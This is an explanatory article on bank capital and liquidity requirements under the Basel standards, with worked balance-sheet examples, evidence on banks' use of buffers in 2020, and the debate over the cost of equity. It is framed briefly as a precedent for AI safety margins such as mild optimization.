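# Bank capital requirements as a precedent for costly safety margins on AI

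## What bank capital is and why banks are made to hold more of it

Bank capital requirements oblige a bank to raise at least a certain share of its funds from its owners instead of borrowing. Losses come out of the owners' money first, so a bank with more of it can lose more before it fails to repay the people it owes. National regulators write the rules, and since 1988 most have followed standards agreed by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. The standards drawn up after the 2007–09 financial crisis also cover liquidity, a bank's ability to find cash quickly.

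### A bank's balance sheet

A bank takes deposits, borrows from investors, and uses the money to make loans and buy securities. The loans and securities are its assets, and the deposits and other borrowings are its debts. Its capital, which companies outside banking call equity, is its assets minus its debts. This capital comes from money that shareholders paid in and past profits that the bank kept.

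Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded with 95 from depositors and other lenders and 5 from shareholders. Some borrowers then default, and the assets lose 6% of their value. The bank now has 94 and still owes 95, so it is insolvent. The shareholders have lost everything, and the lenders are short by 1. If lenders had provided 90 and shareholders 10, the same loss would leave the bank with 94 against debts of 90. The shareholders would lose 6, but the bank could still repay its lenders in full.

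| | 95 debt, 5 equity | 90 debt, 10 equity |
|---|---|---|
| Equity after a 6% loss on assets | −1 (insolvent) | 4 |
| Lenders' loss | 1 | 0 |
| Owners' return after a 6% loss | −100% | −60% |
| Owners' return after a 6% gain | +120% | +60% |

*Interest and running costs left out.*

The last row shows the attraction of debt. In a good year, the thinner the owners' stake, the higher their return on it.

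Bank capital exists to cover unexpected losses, since a bank can build the cost of ordinary defaults into its prices. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a primer for the Bank of England (Farag, Harland and Nixon, 2013), gives the example of a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to pay nothing back. The bank can expect to break even by charging slightly more than 5% interest. Losses can exceed its estimate if many borrowers default together, or if the houses pledged against mortgages sell for less than the bank had assumed.

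### Capital is not idle cash

Capital describes where a bank's money came from. It is not money kept in a vault, although people commonly speak of banks "holding" capital or setting it aside. In both versions of the example, the whole 100 is invested in loans and securities.

Politicians and even the Bank of England have wrongly described capital as money that banks set aside. At a US Senate hearing in December 2023, Senator Tim Scott said a proposed rule would put more capital "on the sidelines" and leave fewer dollars to lend. *The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes Continues* (Admati and Hellwig, 2024) collects this and many similar statements. Admati and Hellwig are economists and leading advocates of much higher capital requirements. The Bank of England's public explainer, *What is capital?*, says banks "set aside" a percentage of their assets as capital, although Farag and colleagues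 had warned against that phrase. In *Capital confusion*, a book excerpt published by the Niskanen Center, Admati and Hellwig compare capital to the down payment on a house. A buyer who puts down $30,000 has $30,000 of equity, all of it invested in the house.

The cash that banks hold, mostly in accounts at the central bank, is called reserves. Reserves are assets, and they do not absorb losses. Admati and Hellwig give the example of a bank with $97 billion of deposits, $3 billion of equity and $15 billion of its assets in cash. If it loses $4 billion on its loans, it has $96 billion of assets left and owes $97 billion, so it is insolvent despite its cash. If it had $85 billion of deposits and $15 billion of equity instead, it would still have $11 billion of equity after the same loss.

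Confusing capital with reserves can make capital requirements seem to reduce lending. In 2010 the British Bankers' Association said that British banks would need £700 billion more capital and would therefore lend £700 billion less. Admati and Hellwig point out that this would follow if the banks had to deposit the money with the Bank of England. Banks that raise £700 billion by selling new shares have that much more to lend.

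A capital rule can still reduce lending, because a bank can raise its ratio of equity to assets either by adding equity or by cutting assets, including loans. The bank with 5 of equity and 95 of debt could reach 10% by selling 5 of new shares and repaying 5 of debt, or by keeping its profits for some years. It could also sell half its assets and repay 50 of debt, leaving equity of 5 against assets of 50. The bank's choice depends on its owners and on what the supervisor allows.

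Cash protects a bank against a different danger, a rush of withdrawals. Depositors can ask for their money at any time, but the bank's loans come due over years, so even a bank whose assets comfortably exceed its debts can run out of cash. The Federal Reserve (2022) has noted that loss of confidence alone can bring down a sound bank. Each danger also worsens the other, because doubts about a bank's capital cause withdrawals, and a bank that must sell assets quickly takes losses that reduce its capital. So regulators now set separate requirements for capital and liquid assets.

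### Why owners choose less than is good for everyone else

If the assets of the bank with 95 of debt are equally likely to gain or lose 6, their average gain is zero, but the shareholders still gain 0.5 on average. They gain 6 in the good case and lose only their 5 of equity in the bad one, because limited liability means that shareholders need not pay a company's debts. The lenders lose the remaining 1 in the bad case, an average loss of 0.5. With 10 of equity, the shareholders would bear the full loss of 6, and the gamble would gain them nothing on average.

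Lenders to an ordinary company anticipate this, so they charge more, write restrictions into the loan, or refuse to lend. Admati and Hellwig observe that healthy companies outside banking rarely have equity below 25% of their assets, though no regulation stops them from borrowing more. Banks typically have much less than 10%, and some of the world's major financial institutions entered the crisis in 2007 with 2% or 3%.

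Those who lend to banks are less watchful. Deposit insurance repays depositors up to a limit when a bank fails, so most of them don't need to care how much capital it has. Investors owed more than the limit may expect the government to rescue a large bank, as governments did in 2008. Both expectations let a bank borrow more cheaply than its risks warrant, and the public covers the difference. Economists call the resulting temptation to take more risk moral hazard. Tax law also encourages companies in every industry to borrow, because they can deduct interest from their taxable profit but not dividends.

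A bank that already has heavy debts has a further reason not to reduce them. If the shareholders in the example put in 5 more and the bank repays 5 of debt, the average value of their stake rises from 5.5 to 10, so they pay 5 to gain 4.5. The other 0.5 goes to the lenders, or to whoever insures them, because they no longer risk a loss. Admati and Hellwig describe this as a ratchet, in which owners resist reducing debt even when the reduction would benefit owners and creditors taken together.

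A bank's troubles also harm other people in ways that no contract with the bank covers. Its failure can interrupt payments and lending, and it can frighten depositors at other banks with similar loans. Harm also begins before failure. Cecchetti, Schoenholtz and Kress (2025), in *Basel Endgame*, describe how a bank short of capital may cut its lending, prolong loans that won't be repaid so that it can avoid recording the loss, or take bigger gambles in the hope of recovery. These harms are externalities, effects on outsiders that the bank has no reason to take into account.

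The US Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) gives two reasons why creditors would not discipline banks enough by moving to well-capitalized ones. The safety net weakens their incentive to move, and no bank or creditor takes into account what its failure would do to the rest of the financial system. Removing deposit insurance to make depositors more careful would address only the first problem. It would also bring back the danger of panics, which were frequent in the United States before deposit insurance.

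### Private cost and social cost

When a bank calls a capital rule expensive, it usually means expensive for the bank. One such expense is losing the tax deduction for interest on debt. If the interest rate is 4% and the tax rate is 25%, a bank that replaces 5 of debt with 5 of equity loses a deduction of 0.2 a year and pays 0.05 more in tax. This is a real cost to shareholders, but the government collects the same 0.05, so society as a whole is no poorer. Similarly, a bank that loses cheap borrowing based on a public guarantee is worse off, but taxpayers no longer carry the risk behind it.

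In the Niskanen Center excerpt, Admati and Hellwig compare banks to a dye maker who must stop dumping waste in a river. The ban costs the dye maker $2 million, but that isn't an argument against the ban, because it is worth $20 million to everyone else.

Social cost is what remains once such transfers cancel out. A capital rule has a social cost if it leads banks to refuse worthwhile loans or to provide fewer of the deposits that people value for payments and safekeeping. Economists have not settled whether requiring more equity has a large social cost. Admati (2024), in a letter to US regulators, says well-designed equity rules have little or none. The Congressional Research Service describes a trade-off between safety and credit, and notes that studies reach different answers because they start from different assumptions.

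A liquidity rule has a more tangible cost than a capital rule because it changes what the bank does with its money. If loans earn 6% and government bonds 3%, a bank that moves 10 of its 100 from loans into bonds earns 0.3 less each year. Farag and colleagues say that central bank reserves, the most liquid asset of all, have a significant opportunity cost because their yield is low. Some borrowers may go without long-term loans as a result of the rule. The idea that a bank sets money aside is therefore roughly right for liquidity, though wrong for capital. Under a capital rule the bank can keep the same assets, and the owners are the first to lose something. In the example, they earn a return of 60% in a good year instead of 120%.

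Neither rule is meant to prevent every bank failure. If banks had to fund themselves entirely with equity, none would fail, but the Congressional Research Service reports a concern that they would lend too little and that business would move outside banking. British supervisors have said that they do not run a zero-failure regime.

### From Basel I to Basel III

Capital rules are much older than the Basel standards. In 1864, US law based the capital a national bank needed to open on the population of its town. A bank in a town of fewer than 6,000 people needed $50,000. Later rules tied the requirement to deposits, and then to assets.

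At the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed, the central bank governors of ten leading economies founded the Basel Committee. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s led the Committee to focus on capital. Members saw the capital ratios of the main international banks getting worse as risks grew, and they also wanted to remove the unequal competition caused by different national rules. The first accord, Basel I, followed in July 1988 and called for capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Each asset counts toward the risk-weighted total according to its supposed risk, so a loan with a 50% weight counts for half its value.

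Basel I sorted assets into a few broad classes and required the same capital for the safest corporate loans as for the riskiest, which gave banks a reason to keep the riskier ones. In 1996 the Basel Committee let banks use their own statistical models to measure the risk of their trading. Basel II, published in June 2004 after almost six years of preparation, extended the use of banks' own estimates to loans and added sections on supervision and public disclosure.

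Countries were still adopting Basel II when the financial crisis began; the United States issued its final rule only in 2007. Banks had borrowed too much and had too few liquid assets. The Swiss bank UBS needed outside help to survive losses on mortgage securities that it had treated as riskless. In the United States, 489 banks failed between 2008 and 2013. The Congressional Research Service concludes from these failures that capital requirements, or at least bank regulation as a whole, had been too weak.

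The Committee published Basel III in December 2010. It required banks to hold more capital and better capital, chiefly common equity, including an extra layer that a bank can dip into only if it limits payouts to shareholders. It also introduced a leverage ratio, which does not use risk weights, and the first international liquidity requirements. In 2017 the Committee completed the package with an output floor, which limits how far a bank can lower its requirement by using its own models. The 2017 reforms were due to apply from January 2023, but several countries are late. The Federal Reserve has scheduled its vote on the final American rules for 10 December 2026, according to an article in an investors' newsletter, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

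### Who makes the standards law

The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that the Committee has no supranational authority and that its decisions have no legal force. Its members, 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, decide by consensus and commit to putting the Committee's standards into their domestic rules on an agreed timetable. The standards are minimums, and any country may exceed them. The Committee presses members to comply mainly by reviewing how faithfully they have carried out the standards and publishing the results, which can embarrass those that fall short.

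Basel standards bind banks only through national or EU law. In the early 1980s, a federal appeals court ruled that American regulators had no power to issue cease-and-desist orders against banks for falling short of capital ratios. Congress gave them that authority in the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983, and without it Basel I would have been only a recommendation in the United States. Regulators there still have to propose each Basel standard as a domestic rule, take public comments and vote. In the European Union, the standards become EU legislation. Even so, virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted Basel I, including many that were not members of the Committee.

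### The bearing on AI safety

Bank capital requirements interest people who study AI safety because some of their proposals have a similar structure. One is mild optimization, which means designing an AI system to seek a good result without pushing for the best one it can find. It is a kind of safety margin, a required distance between how a system is run and the point at which it is expected to become unsafe. A company that accepts such a margin may give up performance and lose customers to a rival that does not, while much of the protection goes to people outside the company. Banks in many countries have worked under this kind of margin for almost four decades, so there is a record of what regulators asked for, what the industry said it would cost and how banks responded. The analogy is weaker when it comes to what is lost, because much of what a bank gives up under a capital rule is transferred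 to someone else, whereas an AI system that optimizes less hard may produce less. That loss would be closer to the kind a liquidity rule imposes.

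## Defining the requirement: the capital and liquidity ratios

Basel III requires a bank to meet several ratios at the same time. Each compares something the bank has, such as equity or easily sold assets, with an estimate of how much it might need. Applying the ratios to one simplified bank makes them easier to compare.

| Assets | | Funding | |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasuries | 20 | Retail deposits | 60 |
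| Mortgages | 40 | Uninsured company deposits | 20 |
| Company loans | 40 | Long-term debt | 12 |
| | | Equity | 8 |
| **Total** | **100** | **Total** | **100** |

All of the bank's equity counts as capital, and none of its long-term debt does. Its loans and its debt mature in more than a year, and it has no off-balance-sheet commitments.

### The minimum capital ratios

The strictest measure of capital is Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), mainly common shares and retained profits. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* sets this minimum:

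CET1 ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 4.5%

In the example, Treasuries have a weight of 0%, mortgages 50% and company loans 100%, so risk-weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 40 = 60. The CET1 ratio is 8 ÷ 60, or 13.3%. A real bank's risk-weighted assets also include amounts for trading losses and for operational failures such as fraud. The weights come from a standard list or, if the supervisor approves, from the bank's internal model, subject to the output floor.

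Two broader minimums also apply. Tier 1 capital, which adds securities such as preferred shares and bonds that convert into shares when a bank is in trouble, must be at least 6% of risk-weighted assets. Total capital, which also includes some long-term debt that ranks behind deposits and ordinary borrowing, must be at least 8%. The example bank has issued none of these securities, so it must meet the 8% minimum with common equity alone. It therefore needs 4.8 in common equity (8% of 60) rather than 2.7 (4.5% of 60).

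### Buffers above the minimum

The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* requires banks to hold a capital conservation buffer of CET1 equal to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, on top of the minimum ratios. *Calibration of the Capital Framework*, a table that the Committee's host, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), attached to the 2010 agreement, lists the resulting requirements as 7% for CET1, 8.5% for Tier 1 and 10.5% for total capital.

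A bank whose capital falls into the conservation buffer can operate as normal, but it must keep a share of its earnings instead of paying them out as dividends, share buybacks or discretionary bonuses. That share rises in bands as the bank's capital gets closer to the minimum. For the example bank, each band starts 3.5 percentage points higher than usual, because common equity must also cover the rest of its 8% minimum.

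| CET1 ratio, bank with enough other capital | CET1 ratio, example bank | Share of earnings the bank must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Above 7% | Above 10.5% | 0% |
| 6.375–7% | 9.875–10.5% | 40% |
| 5.75–6.375% | 9.25–9.875% | 60% |
| 5.125–5.75% | 8.625–9.25% | 80% |
| 4.5–5.125% | 8–8.625% | 100% |

If the example bank loses 3 on its company loans, it has equity of 5 against risk-weighted assets of 57, a ratio of 8.8%. At that ratio, it may pay out no more than 20% of its next earnings. To pay out more, it must raise the excess from investors.

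The limits respond to the 2007–09 crisis. The Basel Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021) recalls that weak banks went on making generous payments to shareholders and staff during that crisis. Under the Committee's standard, banks also should not operate in the buffer range in normal times simply to win market share, and supervisors can set a time limit for a bank that does.

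The countercyclical buffer widens the conservation buffer when lending is growing too fast. Each national authority sets a rate between 0% and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, depending on whether it judges that credit growth is building up risk across the financial system. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect at once. A bank that lends in several countries applies the average of their rates, weighted by its credit exposure to private borrowers in each. If 60% of that exposure is in a country with a 1% rate and 40% is in a country with a 2% rate, the bank's own rate is 1.4%. A rate of 2.5% would raise the example bank's full requirement from 10.5% to 13%, or 7.8 of equity, leaving it 0.2 to spare.

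The largest international banks, known as global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), also face the G-SIB surcharge. Supervisors score each bank on measures such as its size and its links with other institutions. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* sets surcharges of 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% or 3.5% of risk-weighted assets based on these scores. The surcharge makes failure less likely at the banks whose failure would do the most harm, and it gives them a reason not to become more systemically important. The Committee left the 3.5% band empty at the start and will add a higher band if any bank reaches it. A bank that falls short of its surcharge faces the same payout limits and must agree with its supervisor on a plan to restore its capital.

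### The American stress capital buffer

In the United States, the Federal Reserve has replaced the fixed conservation buffer for large banks with one that it sets by an annual stress test. The banks in question have more than $100 billion in assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). The Federal Reserve describes an imaginary severe recession and estimates each bank's losses and income in it. The formula is:

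Stress capital buffer = fall in the CET1 ratio from its starting point to its lowest point in the test + four quarters of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets

The result can't be lower than 2.5%, so a bank that does well in the test must still hold the Basel buffer. If the example bank were large enough to take part, its CET1 ratio might fall from 13.3% to 10% in the imagined recession. With planned dividends equal to 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer would be 3.8%. It would need 11.8% in all, or 7.1 of equity.

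A stress test can detect risks that a flat 2.5% buffer misses, such as a heavy concentration in one kind of loan. But the requirement then depends on the regulator's scenario and models, and it can change every year even if the bank doesn't. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will average the results of a bank's two latest tests to make the buffer steadier, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026).

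### The leverage ratio

The leverage ratio leaves out risk weights:

Tier 1 capital ÷ total exposures ≥ 3%

Total exposures include everything on the balance sheet, plus derivatives and commitments outside it. The example bank's ratio is 8 ÷ 100, or 8%. The Basel Committee's *Calculation* gives the ratio two purposes. The first is to limit borrowing across the banking sector, because heavily indebted banks can damage the economy if they must all shrink at once. The second is to provide a simple backstop in case the risk-weighted figures are too low. For G-SIBs, the framework published by the BIS adds a leverage buffer equal to half the bank's surcharge.

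### The liquidity ratios

The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) measures whether a bank could survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals:

Easily sold assets ÷ net cash outflow over 30 days ≥ 100%

The Basel Committee's *Liquidity Coverage Ratio* describes a scenario in which the bank and the wider market are under stress at the same time. Some depositors and short-term lenders withdraw their money, the bank's credit rating drops by as much as three notches, and customers draw on unused credit lines. The net outflow is the cash the bank would pay out minus the cash it would receive. Receipts can offset at most 75% of the payments, so every bank needs liquid assets equal to at least a quarter of what it might have to pay out.

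The result depends heavily on run-off rates, the share of each kind of funding that the rules assume will leave within the 30 days. These are the main rates for deposits in the Basel Committee's *Cash inflows and outflows*:

| Type of deposit | Assumed run-off |
|---|---|
| Insured retail deposits, from customers with other ties to the bank or in accounts used for everyday payments | 5% (3% in some countries) |
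| Other retail deposits | 10% or more |
| Deposits that companies need for payment and cash management services | 25% |
| Other company deposits, fully insured | 20% |
| Other company deposits, not fully insured | 40% |
| Deposits from banks, insurers and other financial firms | 100% |

If all the example bank's retail deposits qualify for the 5% rate, their outflow is 3. The uninsured company deposits add 8, and the long-term debt adds nothing because it isn't due. If no cash comes in, the LCR is 20 ÷ 11, or 182%. If the retail rate were 10%, it would be 20 ÷ 14, or 143%. If the retail rate were 5% but the company deposits belonged to financial firms, the outflow would be 23, and the bank would fail the test with an LCR of 87%. Depositors can leave much faster than the table assumes, as they did at the American lender Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

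A bank must meet the 100% level in normal times, but the Committee calls it "entirely appropriate" to fall below it during stress. The bank then has to notify its supervisor and explain what happened.

The net stable funding ratio (NSFR) applies a similar idea to a full year:

Available stable funding ÷ required stable funding ≥ 100%

According to the Basel Committee's *Net stable funding ratio*, the ratio is meant to keep banks from relying too much on short-term borrowing from financial markets. Available funding is the part of a bank's equity and debt that it can expect to keep for a year. Required funding is the part of its assets that it could not easily sell or allow to run off in that time. Under the factors in the Basel Committee's *Available and required stable funding*, the example bank's available funding is all of its equity and long-term debt, 95% of its stable retail deposits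 and 50% of its company deposits, or 8 + 12 + 57 + 10 = 87. Its required funding is 5% of its Treasuries and 85% of its mortgages and company loans, or 1 + 34 + 34 = 69. The ratio is 87/69, or 126%.

### Which requirement binds

The example bank satisfies every ratio.

| Requirement | Example bank | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| CET1, with conservation buffer | 13.3% | 7% |
| Total capital, with conservation buffer | 13.3% | 10.5% |
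| Leverage ratio | 8% | 3% |
| LCR | 182% | 100% |
| NSFR | 126% | 100% |

The binding requirement is the one the bank would reach first, and which one that is depends on what happens to the bank. The next table shows how much room the bank would have in three situations before reaching each limit.

| | Total capital with buffer | Leverage ratio | LCR | NSFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses on company loans | 1.9 | 5.2 | No limit | No limit |
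| Selling Treasuries to make company loans | 16.2 | No limit | 9 | No limit |
| New company loans funded by new retail deposits | 16.2 | 167 | 180 | No limit |

The risk-weighted capital requirement binds first when the bank takes losses or funds growth with deposits. If the bank replaces its Treasuries with better-paying loans, it reaches the LCR minimum first. A regulator who looked only at the capital ratio would conclude that the bank could move 16 into loans, when it can move only 9.

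The leverage ratio is far from binding here because the bank's assets are fairly risky, with an average risk weight of 60%. For a bank whose only capital is common equity, the leverage ratio becomes the tighter rule once the average risk weight falls below about 29%, where 10.5% of risk-weighted assets equals 3% of all assets. For example, a bank with 80 of Treasuries and 20 of company loans would need 2.1 of equity under the risk-weighted rule and 3 under the leverage ratio.

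### Choosing the form of a margin

A requirement without risk weights, like Basel I's broad classes, encourages banks to take more risk. If the example bank replaced all its Treasuries with company loans, its leverage ratio would stay at 8% while its CET1 ratio fell from 13.3% to 10%. Under a leverage ratio alone, the bank would earn more interest without needing more capital. An unweighted requirement can also discourage safe and useful activity. When businesses and investors rushed for cash in March 2020, banks had to hold capital against their central bank reserves under the leverage ratio, and several countries temporarily left reserves out of the calculation.

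The case for the unweighted measure is that the weights may be wrong. If the mortgages in the example were as risky as the company loans, risk-weighted assets would be 80 and the true ratio 10%, but the bank would still report 13.3%. The error would not affect a leverage ratio, which also gives banks and their lobbyists fewer numbers to argue over.

Basel III uses both measures, and the results so far favor the combination. The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) found that for most banks the leverage ratio worked as intended, as a backstop to the weighted rules. It found no redundant requirements, though it acknowledged that the rules had become more complex. The Committee was assessing its own work, and most of the data come from the calm years before 2020.

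Regulators must also decide whether a bank may ever use its margin. A hard minimum is clear and easy to enforce, and competitors know that none of them can go below it. But a bank that uses this capital to absorb losses breaches the minimum, which puts its survival in question. A buffer is meant to let the bank lose money and continue to lend, in return for a limit on its dividends. Banks and investors may still treat the top of the buffer as the real minimum, so the Committee kept the payout limits mild at the top of the range.

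Regulators must separately decide whether to vary the requirement over the business cycle. A fixed buffer is predictable and doesn't need anyone to recognize a boom while it is under way. With a varying buffer, banks build up capital when profits make that easy, and the authorities can lower the requirement in a downturn. This works only if the authorities have raised the buffer beforehand. When the pandemic began, only eight of the Committee's 27 member jurisdictions had a countercyclical buffer above zero or had announced one. Authorities raise the buffer in response to rapid credit growth, which could not have predicted the pandemic.

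### What banks did with their buffers in 2020

Covid-19 was the first worldwide test of whether banks would use the buffers. Economies shrank abruptly in the spring of 2020, and the Committee publicly said a "measured drawdown" was appropriate, but almost no bank drew on its buffer. In the Committee's sample of 232 banks, only two were inside their buffers at any point, and one of those already was before the pandemic. The median CET1 ratio fell by only 0.14 percentage points between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2020.

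Most banks had no need to use the buffers. They had entered the pandemic with capital well above the requirements, and governments then supported their borrowers with loans and guarantees. Supervisors also restricted dividends and buybacks at capital levels far above those at which the automatic limits apply. In *Bank capital buffers and lending in the euro area during the pandemic*, Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues (2021) count both spending this extra capital and going below the regulatory threshold as using buffers. Few banks came close enough to the threshold to have to decide whether to go below it.

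Researchers therefore asked whether the banks nearest the threshold lent less than the others. The example bank shows why they might. After its loss of 3, its ratio of 8.8% is legal, and the rules are meant to let it keep lending. To get back to 10.5%, however, it can either raise about 1 of new equity during a recession or let 9.4 of its company loans run off, a quarter of those it has left.

The Committee found that banks that entered the pandemic with less headroom, meaning capital above all their minimums and buffers, lent less during it. By the third quarter of 2020, an extra percentage point of headroom was associated with about 0.6% to 1.1% more growth in lending since early 2019, depending on whether the Committee adjusted for differences such as size and profitability. However, without those adjustments, the gap was already visible at the end of 2019, before the pandemic. The Committee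 also could not fully separate banks' willingness to lend from customers' demand for loans.

Data on individual loans in the euro area account better for loan demand. The Committee also reports an analysis of these data, in which an additional percentage point of headroom was associated with 2.5% more new lending. Banks with less than about three points of headroom behaved differently from the rest. These banks also reduced the average risk weight of their assets by more, which raises a capital ratio without any new capital. The results depended on the distance to the buffer and could not be explained by a low capital ratio alone, which suggests that banks were reacting to the regulatory threshold as well as to their own weakness.

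Their customers felt the effects. An article on the same subject from SUERF, a European association of central bankers and financial economists, found that firms which relied on banks close to the threshold borrowed about 2.5% less during the pandemic than firms that borrowed mostly from other banks, and cut their workforce by close to 1% relative to those firms. Borrowing did not fall in this way at firms that received government-guaranteed loans. Similarly, in the United States, a Federal Reserve working paper found that banks near their regulatory limits cut credit to small private firms that depended on bank loans. They did so even though the Federal Reserve had encouraged banks to use their buffers, according to IFR's *Capital buffers face tweak amid stigma stress*.

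Supervisors gave the Committee several explanations. A third of those who answered its survey mentioned stigma, the fear that investors and rating agencies would see a bank as weak if it used its buffer, so no bank wants to be the first to do so. A fifth said that banks might prefer to save their capital for future losses, which would be a sensible use of it rather than a flaw in the rule. A few said that banks were unsure how their supervisors would react. The Committee could not tell how much of the difference in lending was due to stigma and how much to caution about losses, and it reached no firm conclusion on whether banks would use their buffers in a worse crisis.

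Lowering the requirement seems to work better than letting banks fall short of it. A bank whose requirement drops from 13% to 10.5% gains 2.5 percentage points of headroom without breaching the requirement or facing limits on its dividends. Of the eight jurisdictions with a countercyclical buffer in place or announced, six released it in full and one reduced it. In the Committee's estimates, banks that benefited lent more than others, but the result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis, and the releases coincided with many other forms of support. A follow-up by the Basel Committee (2022) found further evidence that temporary reductions in capital requirements had supported lending, but only limited evidence that reluctance to use liquidity buffers had held lending back.

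Along with those findings, the Committee issued a newsletter on countercyclical buffers with a positive "cycle-neutral" rate. An authority using this approach sets the buffer above zero even when credit growth looks normal, so that it can release the buffer when an unexpected shock hits. Banks hold more capital in ordinary years, and the authority no longer has to predict the crisis.

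## Deciding how large the buffer should be

Basel III calls for banks to hold common equity of at least 7% of risk-weighted assets, but the design of the ratio doesn't explain why the figure is 7% rather than 3% or 20%. To choose a level, a regulator has to compare what an extra percentage point of capital costs the economy with what it saves by making banking crises rarer or milder. Economists disagree about both amounts, and their estimates of the best ratio range from about 9% to 60%, though most are between 10% and 25%.

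### What shareholders charge

Shareholders take losses before lenders do, so they require a higher return. Banks often conclude that replacing debt with equity must raise their costs. In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that this does not follow. If there are no taxes, subsidies or bankruptcy costs, and investors price shares and bonds according to their risk, a company's total funding cost depends only on its assets. The return that shareholders require is then:

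r_E = r_A + (D/E)(r_A − r_D)

Here r_A is the return investors require on the assets as a whole, r_D is the interest rate on the debt, and D and E are the amounts of debt and equity. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, with r_A at 3.5% and r_D at 3%.

| | 95 debt, 5 equity | 90 debt, 10 equity | 90 debt, 10 equity, return on equity held at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required return on equity | 3.5 + 19 × 0.5 = 13% | 3.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 8% | 13% |
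| Yearly cost of equity | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| Yearly cost of debt | 2.85 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| Total funding cost | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Shareholders in the second bank accept 8% because each unit of their money carries half the risk. A 1% fall in the value of the assets takes 20% of a stake of 5, but only 10% of a stake of 10. Shareholders therefore want half the extra return over the interest rate on debt, 5 percentage points instead of 10. The bank's costs are half a point higher in the last column only because that column is calculated as if shareholders still demanded 13% for a much safer investment.

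Dick-Nielsen, Gyntelberg and Thimsen (2024) call the principle behind the theorem conservation of risk. An investor who owned all of a bank's shares and debt would bear the same risk however its funding was split between the two. They add that the principle does not make the split irrelevant, and the dispute about banks is over how much the real world departs from the theorem.

### The dispute over whether equity is expensive

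Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues (2013) argue in *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation* that many claims that equity is expensive rest on the mistake in the last column. They conclude that much higher capital requirements would cost society very little, if anything.

They also object to judging banks by return on equity, which rises with debt as well as with skill. At an interest rate of 5%, a manager who earns 7% on assets and has 20% equity reports a return on equity of 15%. A less productive manager who earns 6.5% but has only 10% equity reports 20%.

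Taxes are the most familiar reason the theorem fails in practice. The extra tax a bank pays when it loses interest deductions is a transfer to the government, but borrowers may still suffer if the bank passes the tax on to them. The government could use the revenue to compensate, for example by cutting other taxes on business investment, but a capital rule doesn't require it to.

Deposits raise a harder problem because losing them, unlike losing a tax deduction, is a loss to society as well as to the bank. People accept low interest on deposits because they can spend or withdraw the money at any time. DeAngelo and Stulz (2013), in *Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks*, model a bank whose customers pay a premium for such liquid claims, with no taxes, deposit insurance or conflicts of interest. High leverage is the best choice in this model because supplying these claims is a large part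 of what makes the bank useful. If customers accept one percentage point less interest for this convenience, a bank that replaces 5 of deposits with equity destroys 0.05 of value a year.

Admati and colleagues answer that banks can raise more equity without giving up deposits. In March 2010, domestic deposits funded 56% of the assets of US commercial banks and equity funded 11%. The remaining third, almost $4 trillion, came from other sources, and banks could replace some of that with shares. A bank can also keep all its deposits and grow by selling shares. In their example, a bank with 90 of deposits and other debts and 10 of equity sells 12.5 of new shares and buys securities with the money, which raises its ratio of equity to assets from 10% to 20%. The extra equity makes its deposits safer, which should make them more useful as money.

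DeAngelo and Stulz's model is a good reason not to treat all bank debt as a by-product of subsidies. It is a weaker guide to how much debt banks should have, because its idealized conditions leave out the failures that capital rules are meant to prevent. A later version of their paper, *High Bank Leverage, Risk Management, and Liquid-Claim Production*, discloses that Stulz sits on the board of a bank affected by capital requirements.

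Selling shares can itself be costly. Managers know more about their bank than investors do, so investors may read a share sale as a sign that the managers think the price is too high. Admati and colleagues point out that a sale sends this signal because managers choose whether to make it. If a regulator makes every bank build up equity on a schedule, a sale reveals little about the bank making it, and banks that suspend dividends can build up equity without selling shares. They also argue that a solvent bank can always offer new investors shares worth what they pay, so a bank that can't raise equity is probably insolvent. This inference is more reliable in calm times than in a crisis, when investors may be unable to tell which banks are solvent.

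### What happens to returns when banks have more equity

The remaining objection comes from stock market data. *Do Strict Capital Requirements Raise the Cost of Capital?* (Baker and Wurgler, 2014) studied almost 4,000 American banks and bank holding companies over 40 years. It first found that more capital makes a bank's shares less risky, as measured by beta, which is how strongly a share moves with the whole market. The banks with the least capital had a beta of 0.93, and those with the most had a beta of 0.50.

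The 30% of bank shares with the lowest betas earned 0.16 percentage points a month more than the 30% with the highest, although the theorem implies that safer shares should earn less. Economists have found the same pattern in other industries and call it the low-risk anomaly. One explanation is that some investors overpay for volatile shares because they treat them like lottery tickets, while limits on borrowing and on betting against shares keep other investors from correcting the price.

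If the anomaly persists, making a bank's shares safer does little or nothing to reduce the return it must offer investors. Baker and Wurgler estimate that raising Tier 1 capital by ten percentage points of risk-weighted assets would add 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points to a bank's average cost of funds. That would more than double the gap between this cost and the yield on US Treasuries, which was typically only 0.4 percentage points over their sample. They still think significantly higher requirements may be worthwhile once all the costs and benefits are counted. Even 40 years of past returns are an uncertain guide to what investors will require in future.

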